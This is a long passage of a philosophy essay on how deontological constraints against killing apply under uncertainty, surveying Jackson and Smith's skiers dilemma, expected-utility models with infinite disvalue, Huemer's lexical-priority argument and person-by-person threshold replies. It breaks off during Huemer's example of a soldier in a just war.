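# Deontological constraints against harming and small probabilities of catastrophe

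## Constraints against harming and the problem of uncertain harm

Deontological ethics is a family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act does not depend only on how good its results are. Its main rival, consequentialism, holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would have a better outcome. Deontologists and consequentialists disagree most sharply about harm. Most deontologists think that some ways of treating people, above all killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would make the world better. Philosophers call such a prohibition a constraint, and have usually discussed it through imaginary cases in which the agent knows exactly what each choice will cause. Real agents almost never know this, and it is much less clear what a constraint against killing implies for an act that probably won't kill anyone but might, or for an act with a tiny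 chance of killing a great many people.

### What a constraint is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the stock example, a case called Transplant. Five hospital patients will die unless each gets a new organ, and their surgeon could save all five by killing a healthy patient for organs. If nothing else is at stake, a consequentialist has to conclude that the surgeon may, and indeed should, do this, which nearly everyone finds abhorrent.

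A constraint is a moral prohibition on a type of act that holds even when breaking it would prevent more acts of the same type. Transplant alone does not quite isolate this idea, because someone could object to killing the one only because they think a killing is a much worse event than a death from disease. In a modified case, murderers are going to kill the five, and the surgeon can stop those murders only by committing one. Killing the one would minimise the number of killings, but a person who accepts a constraint against killing still thinks it wrong. Constraints can cover other acts besides killing. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* gives the example of breaking a promise to minimise promise-breaking by other people, which deontologists also think wrong.

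Deontologists recognize that this seems odd. If killings are so terrible, why refuse to commit one to prevent five? The usual answer is that the reason not to kill is agent-relative, meaning that each person has a reason not to kill, which is different from a reason to make killing rare. Critics find that answer self-absorbed because it puts avoiding one's own wrongdoing above preventing a worse outcome. Another answer is that wrongs done to different people cannot be added up, since no single person suffers the total. But then it is hard to see why harms to different people should add up, and if they don't, five deaths are no worse than one, a conclusion few deontologists want to accept. The paradox remains unsolved, but the problem of risk arises for anyone who accepts constraints, however they respond to the paradox.

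### Absolute and moderate constraints

An absolute constraint is one that no amount of good can override. Immanuel Kant gave the notorious example in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). A murderer asks a householder whether his intended victim, the householder's friend, is inside. The French writer Benjamin Constant had argued that the householder may lie, because nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant replied that people have an unconditional duty to be truthful in statements they cannot avoid making, since even a kindly lie weakens the trust on which contracts depend and so wrongs humanity in general. The essay gives a very clear example of a rule without exceptions, but it may be a misleading guide to Kant's ethics. According to Cambridge University Press' *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (2025), it is a work in the philosophy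 of law, and Kant took the argument about contracts from a pamphlet that Michaelis published in 1750.

Kant also considered uncertainty in this story. The friend may have slipped out unnoticed. If the householder lies and says the friend has gone, and the murderer then meets the friend in the street, Kant holds the householder answerable for the death. An honest answer might have kept the murderer searching the house until the neighbours caught him. This reasoning is lopsided, since Kant holds the liar responsible for bad luck but excuses the truth-teller from it. But it does bring out a difference between lying and killing. A speaker knows whether she is lying, whatever happens next, so she can obey the rule against lying without predicting the outcome. Whether an act is a killing depends on whether somebody dies of it, and the agent may not know that when she acts.

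The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defended an absolute prohibition on murder. In 1956 she opposed Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, arguing that he had authorised mass murder at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. As Stuchlik recounts in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* (2024), she took the decision as evidence that the university's members could not bring themselves to condemn murder without exception, and she blamed Oxford moral philosophy for this failure. Two years later she extended the complaint to the well-known English moralists from Henry Sidgwick onwards. Some of them were deontologists, but she thought this mattered little compared with their shared rejection of absolute prohibitions.

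For Anscombe, not every act that causes death is murder. If a man pours his wife a drink that he has every reason to believe is gin, and it turns out to be petrol and kills her, Stuchlik reports that Anscombe would call this a tragic accident, not murder. She also thought that someone who foresees a death as a side effect, but does not intend it, is sometimes free of guilt. A prohibition this narrow leaves out many risky acts, but uncertainty can still arise in applying it. For example, a person who shoots at someone threatening her may be unsure whether he is a wrongful aggressor, whom many philosophers think she may kill, or an innocent person who has become dangerous through no fault of his own.

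Many deontologists find absolutism too hard to accept in extreme cases. Suppose a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. On a moderate view, the torture is permissible, but only because the good at stake is far greater than the harm done. Torture might be wrong when it would save two lives and permissible when it would save a thousand. This position is often called "threshold deontology". The threshold is an amount of good, not a probability. Some versions set the same threshold for every constraint, while others raise it with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes far more to justify stepping on a baby than stepping on a snail.

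One objection is that any particular threshold looks arbitrary, since it is unclear why it should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. The philosopher Larry Alexander has pointed out a stranger consequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology describes. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, an agent could apparently put one more person in danger, reach the threshold, and then kill an innocent person to save them all. Moderate deontologists face puzzles like this one, which absolutists avoid only by accepting that the million must be left to die. It is a separate question how much weight a moderate constraint has when the harm is merely possible.

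### Why doing harm counts for more than allowing it

A constraint against killing makes sense only if killing someone is harder to justify than letting someone die. Warren Quinn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, defends this difference by appeal to a person's ownership of his body. If others could rightly kill him whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, he would have no real say over his body, and it would in effect be common property. One objection is that this shows only that some rights must take priority, not why those should be rights against interference. Fiona Woollard argues in response that people own their bodies and belongings only if others may not harmfully intrude on them and the owners are not always required to make them available for others' use. On her view, the need for both protections explains why there is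 a constraint against doing harm and, often, a permission to allow it.

James Rachels thought it was a mistake to draw a moral distinction between doing and allowing harm. He compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who comes to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Most people struggle to see any moral difference. Quinn replies that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and that two acts with no justification can be equally vile. That seems right, and a case from Frances Kamm supports it. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a different five. If doing harm were no harder to justify than allowing it, either choice should be acceptable, yet it seems plain that the bystander must leave the trolley alone.

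None of this depends on the harm being certain. Imagine a poisoner who adds small doses to her victim's meals, with a 20% chance that the poison will not work. If the victim dies, the poisoner has killed him, and nobody would say that she merely allowed his death because he might have survived. Before he eats, however, we can say only that her act has an 80% chance of killing him. Applying a constraint at that point requires an account of what people ought to do when they do not know how their acts will turn out.

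### The doctor and the three drugs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* introduces the subject with a 1991 example from Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient, John, with a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

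In one sense Jill ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is in fact the cure, because that is what would be best for John. Philosophers call this the fact-relative "ought". It is no use to Jill, who cannot act on it. Nor does it match the way people assign blame: if she gambled on B and happened to cure him, they would still think she had behaved terribly. There must be another sense in which she ought to prescribe drug A. This is the evidence-relative "ought": what a person ought to do given the evidence available, whatever the facts turn out to be. (Some philosophers prefer a belief-relative version, which depends on what Jill actually believes. It would give a different answer if she had misjudged her evidence.)

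Lazar has a similar example about firefighters, who sometimes burn off undergrowth to reduce the danger of a bushfire. If the wind is going to turn towards the town that afternoon, lighting the fire in the morning is wrong given the facts. But if no forecast gave any sign of the change, lighting it may still be permissible given what the firefighters know.

Doing whatever is most likely to be right in the fact-relative sense is a bad rule for acting under uncertainty, because it counts how likely an act is to be a mistake and ignores how bad the mistake would be. In Jill's case, drugs B and C each have a one-in-two chance of being the right prescription. Drug A has no chance, since Jill knows that one of the other drugs would do better. Under the rule, she should therefore prescribe B or C, which means taking a one-in-two risk of killing John for the sake of slightly better skin.

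### Expected utility

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, takes account of both. Each possible outcome *O* of an act gets a number *U(O)*, its utility, which is higher the more reason there is to bring that outcome about. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(act) = Σ P(*O*) × *U(O)*

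An agent ought to choose an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty, a complete cure for John has a utility of +100, a partial cure +90, and his death −100. Drugs B and C are equally likely to be the complete cure, and for simplicity, drug A is certain to bring a partial cure.

| Prescription | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected utility |
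|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | +90 | +90 | (0.5 × 90) + (0.5 × 90) = 90 |
| Drug B | +100 | −100 | (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0 |
| Drug C | −100 | +100 | (0.5 × −100) + (0.5 × 100) = 0 |

Drug A easily has the higher expected utility, as it should, but this changes as the risk from drug B shrinks. Let *q* be the chance that drug B kills John. Its expected utility is then 100(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 100 − 200*q*, which is more than 90 whenever *q* is below 5%. On these figures, Jill ought to accept a 4% chance of killing her patient to improve on a partial cure for a rash. Most readers will conclude that −100 is far too mild for a death. With death at −10,000, the limit drops to just under one in a thousand. Whatever finite value we give the death, the better cure is worth the risk if the chance of death is small enough.

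Deontologists might suspect that expected utility theory is just consequentialism stated mathematically. Lazar, who is a deontologist, thinks this suspicion helps explain why they have been slow to deal with risk, but he argues that it is partly misplaced. A utility in this sense measures how strongly the reasons favour an outcome, which need not be the amount of welfare in it, and the description of an outcome can include the fact that the agent killed someone. A deontologist can therefore count a killing as much worse than a death the agent failed to prevent. The suspicion is more justified when it comes to the usual arguments for maximising expected utility. The most familiar one is that the policy brings the best results on average over the long run, but someone who accepts constraints already denies that good results overall are enough to justify an act. Lazar wants a decision theory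 built for deontologists, partly because engineers already base artificial agents on decision theory, and he expects those agents all to be consequentialists if there is no deontological version.

### A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing

Jackson's case does not involve constraints against harming. The risk and the benefit both fall on John, and Jill's only concern is what would be best for him. The situation is different when one person bears the risk and someone else gets the benefit, as happens every day on the roads.

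Someone who drives a friend to the airport has a very small chance of hitting and killing a pedestrian, who gains nothing from the trip. If she knew that the drive would kill him, a constraint against killing would forbid her to go for the sake of her friend's convenience. An absolutist would add that she could not go even if her friend were a surgeon flying out to save five lives. But she knows only that there is a very small risk, and it seems obvious that she may drive. A requirement that she first be certain of killing nobody would be excessive, and perhaps impossible to satisfy, because almost anything a person does might lead to an innocent death.

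If the chance of killing the pedestrian rose from one in many millions to one in a thousand, and then to one in two, most people would at some point tell her to stay at home. The rule "do not kill the innocent" includes no probabilities, so it does not determine that point. It also does not determine whether the acceptable risk depends on the reason for the trip, so that transporting a surgeon might justify a risk that a holiday would not. Defenders of moderate constraints can at least appeal to weighing the risk against the benefit. Absolutists hold that no benefit could justify killing the pedestrian for certain, and they need to explain how an ordinary lift to the airport can justify a small chance of killing him. Jackson and Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that none of the simple rules available to absolutists works.

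## Jackson and Smith's dilemma for absolute prohibitions

As Chad Lee-Stronach (2018) explains in *Morality Under Risk*, Jackson and Smith were concerned with absolute prohibitions on acts of some kind K, where an act belongs to K regardless of the alternatives to it. A ban on killing innocent people is the obvious example. Jackson and Smith thought this independence from alternatives was the distinctive feature of absolutism in Kant and in the Catholic tradition. They did not mean to attack every exceptionless rule. In a loose sense nearly all moral theories are absolutist, since even classical utilitarianism absolutely forbids acts that fail to maximise utility. But whether an act maximises utility depends on what else the agent could have done.

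Other philosophers had already noticed that such prohibitions are hard to apply to risky acts. Robert Nozick discussed the problem for theories of natural rights in 1974, and in 1991 Shelly Kagan argued that deontologists must count all risks of harm as wrongful, or none of them, or only those beyond some arbitrary threshold. Jackson and Smith sharpened this choice into a dilemma between forbidding every act that might break the prohibition and forbidding only acts that are certain to break it. A probability threshold is the obvious way to avoid both options, so they also had to show that a threshold fails.

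### Forbidding every risk, or only certainties

If an absolutist forbids every act that might kill an innocent person, driving to the airport is wrong, and so is almost everything else people do. Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that some other prohibitions fare even worse, such as an absolute ban on acts that might break a promise. For anything a person might do this afternoon, there is a tiny chance that she once promised not to do it and has since forgotten. The same is true of doing nothing, because she may have promised to act. All her options are therefore equally wrong, and the rule can't help her choose between them.

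She could round very small chances down to zero. That may well be sensible, but it effectively sets a threshold, which needs the same defence as any other.

At the opposite extreme, an absolutist could apply the prohibition only when the agent is certain to break it. This avoids the paralysis, but the prohibition then applies to almost nothing. The poisoner whose dose has a 20% chance of failing is not certain to kill her victim. Neither is a man who fires at somebody's head from a yard away, since his gun might jam. On Huemer's version of this rule, an agent who is less than certain must still consider the consequences, and the benefits may have to be much larger than the harm before she can go ahead. So the rule doesn't license reckless killing, but it makes the absolutist reason like a moderate deontologist except in cases of complete certainty, which practically never arise.

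### Treating a violation as infinitely bad

Expected utility theory seems to offer a more systematic approach, because it already combines probabilities with values. But it would need to assign a killing a utility that no amount of good can outweigh. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025; not Michael Smith, Jackson's co-author) illustrates the problem using the view that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one innocent death. If each headache has a utility of −1 and a death has a utility of −1,000,000, then 1,000,001 headaches are worse than the death. Any other finite utility for the death only changes how many headaches it takes. If every headache adds the same amount of disvalue, the death must have a utility of minus infinity to represent this view.

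An infinite number stays infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. Smith imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medications would each cure the disease, but each might also cause a fatal reaction. If a successful cure has a utility of +100, the expected utilities are as follows.

| Medication | Chance of a fatal reaction | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × −∞) = −∞ |
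| Second | 1% | (0.99 × 100) + (0.01 × −∞) = −∞ |
| Third | 0.000001% | (0.99999999 × 100) + (0.00000001 × −∞) = −∞ |

The doctor should obviously choose the third medication, which is twenty million times less likely to kill the patient than the first. But all three have the same expected utility. Lee-Stronach argues that because they tie for the highest expected utility, the doctor may choose any of them, rather than being in a tragic situation where every option is forbidden. A model meant to represent an absolute concern for life therefore allows her to take a one-in-five risk of killing her patient for no reason.

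The model is much too strict when a completely safe option is available. Suppose a woman could drive to the pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend who feels a headache coming on. The drive has a minute chance of killing a pedestrian, so its expected utility is minus infinity, and she must let her friend suffer. The same would be true if a million people had headaches, because on this model a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a death is as bad as a certain death.

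The problem gets worse if we also give infinite positive value to fulfilling an absolute duty. Christian Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, notes that every act plausibly has some chance of fulfilling a duty and some chance of violating one. Its expected utility is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so the theory can't rank any options.

It is less clear how strongly this counts against absolutism. As Tarsney says, we need not take the infinities literally. A Kantian who refuses to lie doesn't do so because she believes a lie contains an infinite quantity of wrongness. The infinite value is only a way of representing the claim that no ordinary consideration can outweigh the duty. If it represents that claim badly, the problem may be the number rather than absolutism. Martin Smith agrees that the critics rely on modelling assumptions that nobody is obliged to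 make. But the doctor's case does show that absolutists cannot simply put "infinitely bad" into the standard formula and calculate the answer.

### Two skiers

Most people first think that the prohibition must begin to apply at some level of risk between zero and certainty. An act with a lower chance of breaking the prohibition may be permissible if there is a good enough reason for it, and an act with a higher chance is wrong whatever the reason. Jackson and Smith tested this idea with a case about skiers.

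A skier is heading down a mountain and will set off an avalanche that kills ten innocent people unless he is shot dead. He may be trying to kill them, or he may be unaware of the danger. Suppose that a person with a rifle accepts a moral theory on which she ought to kill a culpable aggressor in defence of others, but is absolutely forbidden to kill an innocent threat, meaning someone who endangers others through no fault of his own. If the threshold for the prohibition is a 5% chance of innocence, and the chance that the skier is innocent is 4%, she ought to shoot.

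Now suppose a second skier, on a different path, will start an avalanche that kills ten other people. He also has a 4% chance of being innocent, independent of whether the first skier is innocent. There are four possibilities.

| | Second skier culpable | Second skier innocent |
|---|---|---|
| First skier culpable | 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% | 0.96 × 0.04 = 3.84% |
| First skier innocent | 0.04 × 0.96 = 3.84% | 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% |

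If she shoots both, she kills an innocent person unless both are culpable. The probability that at least one is innocent is 3.84% + 3.84% + 0.16%, or 7.84%, which is over the threshold. (In general, if each skier has a probability *p* of being innocent, this probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − *p*².) So she ought to shoot the first skier and she ought to shoot the second, but she is forbidden to shoot both. This is the accumulation problem, in which acts that each fall below a probability threshold can together exceed it.

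Jackson and Smith called this an "especially implausible kind of moral dilemma", and it does seem stranger than the familiar kind. Someone who has promised to be in two places at once physically can't keep both promises. The shooter could physically do both of the things she ought to do, and only the threshold makes them incompatible.

Lowering the risk from each shot would only delay the problem. If each skier has a 0.1% chance of being innocent, the chance that at least one is innocent passes 5% with fifty-two skiers. For any threshold short of certainty, enough independent acts will together exceed it, provided that each carries at least some fixed risk. Jackson and Smith noted the resemblance to the lottery paradox, a puzzle about belief: it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose, yet unreasonable to believe that they all will.

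The problem arises only if the risks are not perfectly correlated. If the shooter knew that the skiers were either both murderers or both oblivious, the chance that she would kill anyone innocent would be 4% whether she shot one or both, and there would be no conflict.

A defender of a threshold might answer that we should judge each shot on its own and never add up the risks. Then the shooter may kill both skiers, because neither shot is too risky. Jackson and Smith reply with a variant in which she has only one bullet, but is such a good shot that she can kill both skiers with it. Firing it is a single act with a 7.84% chance of killing an innocent person, so it is forbidden. Yet with two bullets she may kill the same two people, on the same evidence, to save the same twenty lives, and it is very hard to believe that the number of bullets makes this difference.

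Tarsney thinks that the skiers are a symptom of a deeper problem. An absolutist has to say that it is sometimes permissible to risk killing an innocent person and never permissible to do it for certain, and he argues that a series of small steps leads from one to the other:

1. An agent may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten innocent people for certain.
2. If so, a thousand agents may each do this separately, with different people at risk and different people saved. (The chance that at least one innocent person dies is now about 99.996%.)
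3. If so, one agent may do it on a thousand separate occasions during her life.
4. If so, she may do it a thousand times at once. Tarsney imagines an alien with a thousand fingers and a button for each.
5. If so, she may use a master button that has the same effect as pressing all the others.
6. If so, she may press the master button even when the others are gone and she has just one choice to make.
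7. If so, she may press it even when the risks are linked in such a way that exactly ten of the thousand people she kills will be innocent.
8. If so, she may press it even when she knows the names of those ten.

By the end, the agent is permitted to kill ten innocent people for certain to save ten thousand, which an absolutist denies. Tarsney wants to defend a threshold, but he concedes that each step is hard to reject. Someone who rejects step 3, for example, has to say that each of us has a lifetime limit on moral risk, so that a person may be forbidden to save ten people today because of other rescues she carried out years ago. He considers step 6 the least implausible to deny, but denying it means that whether the alien may kill these thousand people depends on whether she could have spared some of them individually. It is not obvious why that should matter if she was going to kill all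 of them anyway.

### Where the threshold comes from

I have used 5% for the sake of the example.

Jackson and Smith's argument works just as well with a threshold of 1% or 20%, and nothing in the idea of a constraint favours one of these figures over the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty asks what principled basis there could be for limiting the risk of killing to 0.1% rather than 0.2% or 0.01%. Different constraints could have different thresholds, but each threshold would need its own justification.

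Tarsney separates two complaints here. The first is that any particular number seems unmotivated, and it is unclear how anyone could discover the right one. The second is that it seems odd for there to be a sharp line at all. Suppose someone has a ticket to a big game but vaguely remembers promising to help paint a friend's house that afternoon. It would be strange if she could go to the game with a clear conscience when the chance that she had promised was 27%, but was strictly forbidden to go when it was 28%.

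A defender could say that the threshold is vague, like the line between a hill and a mountain. That seems a fair answer to the demand for an exact number, but it is less convincing against the complaint about sharpness. For an absolutist, saving ten lives may be enough to justify a risk a little below the threshold, while saving a billion lives is not enough to justify one a little above it. Vagueness doesn't explain why there should be such an enormous difference between risks that are nearly the same size.

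### Huemer's generalisation

Huemer argues that the problem affects any view that includes lexical priority, not just deontological ones. Such a view ranks one consideration above another so that no quantity of the lower can outweigh the higher. An absolute constraint is one example. Another is Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music.

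Suppose an act would certainly produce a great deal of the lesser good, but has a probability *p* of violating the higher consideration. Huemer sees three possible views. On Zero Risk Tolerance, the agent must refuse whenever *p* is above zero. On Maximal Risk Tolerance, she may go ahead whenever *p* is below one, if the benefit is large enough. On the Risk Threshold View, whether she may go ahead depends on whether *p* is above or below some threshold between zero and one. He rejects the Risk Threshold View because it conflicts with a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both.

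The "whether or not" clauses are essential. Huemer describes a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but which explodes if she cuts both. This is not a counterexample, because cutting the red wire is right only if she does not also cut the blue one. By contrast, shooting one skier does not affect whether the other is innocent or what shooting him would achieve.

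When the higher consideration is something to promote, the conflict is with a mirror-image principle, "Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right". A donor has $20,000 to help poor people or support two struggling artists, who need $10,000 each. For each artist, the chance that the money leads to a masterpiece is just below the threshold. Each gift taken separately is a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. But the chance of at least one masterpiece from the two gifts is above the threshold, so the donor ought to make both.

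Huemer's main example against absolutists is the criminal courts. He prefers it to the skiers because many absolutists, Anscombe among them, don't accept that killing an innocent threat is always wrong, but Anscombe did hold that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Courts could never punish anybody if they had to be certain of guilt, but if they accept anything less, they will almost certainly punish some innocent people over many trials, and whoever sets up the system knows this.

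Extreme caution in each case doesn't help much. Huemer considers a policy of punishing defendants only if the chance that they are innocent is below a thousandth of the threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the limit is one in 20,000, which is far stricter than the standard any real court applies. Yet if every conviction came close to that limit, the risk of convicting at least one innocent person would pass 5% after roughly a thousand convictions, and a million convictions would include about fifty innocent people. If the threshold applies to the whole series, the policy is absolutely forbidden.

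It is also unclear whose convictions count toward the total. If everyone's count, the standard of proof has to rise with each new trial anywhere in the country. If only a juror's own convictions count, jurors on the same case might need different standards of proof. Huemer imagines one jury that may convict at 95% confidence, while another needs 99% because it has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent.

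An absolutist has a reasonable reply to the courts example, which is that there is a difference between knowing that some defendants will be innocent and knowing that this one is. Anscombe's prohibition is most naturally about the second. A judge who sentences a man on strong evidence doesn't knowingly punish the innocent, even if she knows that courts make mistakes. But this only helps with the system as a whole. A judge who thinks it 90% likely that the man in front of her is innocent doesn't know that he is, and surely an absolutist must forbid her to punish him. To explain why, the absolutist needs some account of how likely innocence has to be, and so returns to the three views that Huemer started with. (Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch have proposed limiting the risk to each individual instead of the total, to which Huemer replies that this can favour endangering many people over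 endangering one.)

### Limiting the prohibition to intended harm

Anscombe's distinction between intended deaths and foreseen side effects is part of the doctrine of double effect. An absolutist who forbids only intended harm seems able to accept zero tolerance. A pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but he can apparently be certain that he doesn't intend to kill them.

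Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be completely certain of their own intentions, since there is at least some chance that unconscious intentions exist and that the pilot has one. Huemer thinks a defender could answer this by forbidding only conscious intentions, and he puts more weight on a different objection. The person who shoots a skier certainly intends to kill him, but she doesn't know whether he is innocent, and she can't find out by examining her own intentions.

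The defender could say that an agent violates the prohibition only if she intends to harm someone innocent *as such*, so that the victim's innocence is part of her aim. But that would excuse a pilot who bombs a city to terrify the enemy into surrender. His plan would work equally well if everyone in the city turned out to be a soldier, so his victims' innocence is not part of his aim. Defenders of double effect regard terror bombing as a standard example of what their doctrine forbids. They would presumably say that it is enough for the pilot to have good reason to believe that his victims are innocent. But then they have to say how good the reason must be, which is a question about probability, so narrowing the prohibition does not solve the problem in the skiers case.

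### The extension to moderate deontology

Ten years later, in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*, Jackson and Smith (2016) pressed the arbitrariness objection and extended their argument in two ways. First, they showed that risks can accumulate for a single person as well as across different people. In Lee-Stronach's version of their case, a patient has three life-threatening conditions, each needing its own drug, and each drug might harm her. If each drug has a 4% chance of harming her and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. With a threshold of 5%, the doctor may give any one of the drugs but not all three. Counting each person's risk separately does not avoid this problem, because there is only one patient.

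Jackson and Smith also argued that moderate deontologists face the problem. This matters because many deontologists are moderates and might have thought that the 2006 argument didn't apply to them. A moderate who would kill an innocent person to save a thousand lives, but not to save ten, still needs to decide whether to kill a skier who is probably a murderer when ten lives are at stake. If she uses a probability threshold to decide, she will run into the same conflict over two skiers as the absolutist.

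Huemer had been more optimistic about moderates. He suggests that if killing an innocent person for certain gives an agent a reason of finite weight *W* against acting, a probability *p* of doing so gives her a reason of weight *p* × *W*. Suppose that saving a thousand lives would outweigh the certain killing. A 0.9% chance that a skier is innocent then counts for as much as nine lives, so the agent may shoot him to save ten. For two such skiers, the reasons against shooting equal eighteen lives and shooting saves twenty, so she may shoot both, with one bullet or with two. At a 4% chance of innocence, each shot would need to save more than forty lives, so she may not shoot either skier. On this view, the accumulation problem does not arise. Whether the 2016 argument succeeds against moderates therefore depends largely on whether they can accept this kind of discounting. Tarsney thinks that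 accepting it gives up most of what made deontology distinctive.

In 2006, Jackson and Smith rejected the absolutist rules they examined, but they did not prove that no other rule could work. Lee-Stronach supplies a proof for theories that forbid acts without regard to the alternatives. He shows that no such theory can meet all of his minimal conditions, which include that some risky acts are permissible and that some are wrong even though they are not certain to break the prohibition. But he denies that many absolutists hold such a theory. An absolutist could instead forbid choosing an act with a higher expected number of killings than some other available act. That prohibition has no exceptions, and it gives the right answer about the doctor with three medications. It also relies on a comparison between alternatives, which Jackson and Smith expressly excluded from their definition of absolutism.

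## Defences of a probability threshold

In 2008 the *Journal of Philosophy* published two replies to Jackson and Smith, both of which keep the probability threshold. In the simpler reply, by Patrick Hawley, an agent first eliminates every option whose chance of breaking the prohibition is above the threshold, then chooses among the rest, as Lee-Stronach describes it. In the case of the two skiers, each has a 4% chance of being innocent, and suppose the threshold is 5%. Shooting both carries a 7.84% risk, so the shooter eliminates that option, kills one skier, and lets the other skier's ten victims die. These instructions are consistent, but the case for shooting the second skier is exactly as good as the case for shooting the first.

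Lee-Stronach adds an example in which the rule does worse. A doctor has to treat thirty patients with the same symptoms. For each patient, drug A has a 90% chance of being the right drug and a 10% chance of doing harm, and drug B has the opposite odds. The chance that drug A suits all thirty is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so giving it to everyone is about 96% likely to harm somebody. Even a threshold as lax as 95% rules out that option. Yet drug A is the best choice for each patient, and switching any of them to drug B would raise that patient's risk of harm from 10% to 90%.

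Hawley's rule goes wrong here because it adds together risks that fall on different people. The other reply denies that this total matters.

### A threshold for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold for deontologists who think that constraints exist for the sake of the individuals they protect. On this view, killing is wrong because of something the victim is entitled to object to. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, places Aboodi, Borer and Enoch among philosophers who understand duties as demands that people can make on one another. In his example, I ought not to kill Jane because she is entitled to demand that I don't, however good or bad the outcome would be.

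If that is the point of the constraint, the shooter has to justify the risk to each person who bears it. The first skier bears a 4% chance of being killed while innocent. She can answer his objection by pointing to the ten people below him and the strong evidence that he is a murderer. Shooting the second skier does not make the first more likely to be innocent or weaken her answer to him. The second skier has the same objection and gets the same answer. There is a 7.84% chance that at least one of them is innocent, but each man bears only a 4% risk, and the pair is not a further person with its own right against being shot.

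Aboodi and colleagues therefore adopt a person-by-person threshold, which applies to each individual's risk, not to the total risk that someone is wronged. The number of bullets then makes no difference, because the shooter exposes each of the two skiers to a 4% risk of wrongful death whether she fires two bullets or performs a single act with one. Each risk is below the 5% threshold, so she may fire in both cases, even if the only way to kill either man is to kill both.

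The claim that several small chances of killing do not add up seems to have support beyond the one awkward example it resolves. Some deontologists already hold that wrongs done to different people do not add up, and they use this to explain why nobody may kill one person to prevent five killings. If five certain killings do not combine into a larger wrong that could justify a sixth, it would be odd for several small chances of killing to combine into a larger wrong that forbids a rescue.

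The same reasoning applies to criminal courts. Huemer accepts that a court system can be almost certain to punish some innocent people every year while exposing any particular person to only a small risk of wrongful punishment. On the person-by-person view, this near-certainty violates nobody's rights. Aboodi and colleagues also appeal to the difference between intending and foreseeing. People who run the courts foresee that some convictions will be mistaken, but they do not intentionally violate the constraint if the evidence against each defendant is strong enough.

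The defence depends on who holds the right. Lee-Stronach points out that it fails if groups have rights, because the two skiers could then object together. It also fails if the duty is owed to people in general, whoever they turn out to be, since the shooter has a 7.84% chance of wronging *someone*. The defence therefore requires the duty to be owed to particular people. Lee-Stronach thinks this creates a problem in cases where people would not exist without the choice that endangers them. If a policy changes who is born and also leaves those people with a serious illness, it is hard to say which particular person it has made worse off.

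### Several risks to the same person

A threshold applied to each person separately cannot prevent risks from accumulating when they all fall on one person. Huemer made this objection in 2010. In Jackson and Smith's example, a patient's three drugs are each safe enough alone but too risky together.

Huemer considers this less troubling than the original problem, because series of risks to one person are rarer than series of risks to many. The medical case may also be easier than it looks. If what matters is what the patient is entitled to object to, she would hardly object that the doctor treated all three conditions instead of leaving one to kill her.

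That answer does not work when the benefits go to other people. Suppose a man lives on a narrow mountain road, and each time an ambulance races past, it has a 4% chance of killing him and is certain to save ten patients. A plan to make twenty such trips has a 56% chance of killing him, and he can fairly complain because he alone bears the risk. But on each morning that he is still alive, the next trip exposes him to only another 4% risk. So the driver may make each trip when the time comes, even though she may not plan to make all twenty.

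One could try to settle such cases by deciding what counts as one act. The doctor may not give the patient's treatment if it is a single act, but she may perform each part if it is three acts. Lee-Stronach objects that choosing a description because it gives the right answer is ad hoc, and he expects new cases to require similar choices. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, he also proves a result about theories that ignore an act's alternatives. If such a theory allows some risks and forbids others that fall short of certainty, it cannot always give the same verdict on a single act and on a morally equivalent series of acts. Its defenders would have to show that a single act and a series are never morally equivalent.

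### Many risks just below the threshold

Huemer's second objection is more serious. Suppose that the threshold is 10%, and that Joe, a soldier in a just war, can end the war in three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it took. Killing non-combatants violates their rights, but killing enemy combatants violates nobody's rights.

1. Joe can shoot the brother of the enemy leader, who will then surrender out of fear. There is a 10.1% chance that the brother is an innocent non-combatant.
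2. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside. There is a 10% chance that all of them are innocent non-combatants and a 90% chance that all are combatants.
3. He can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each city contains a million innocent people.

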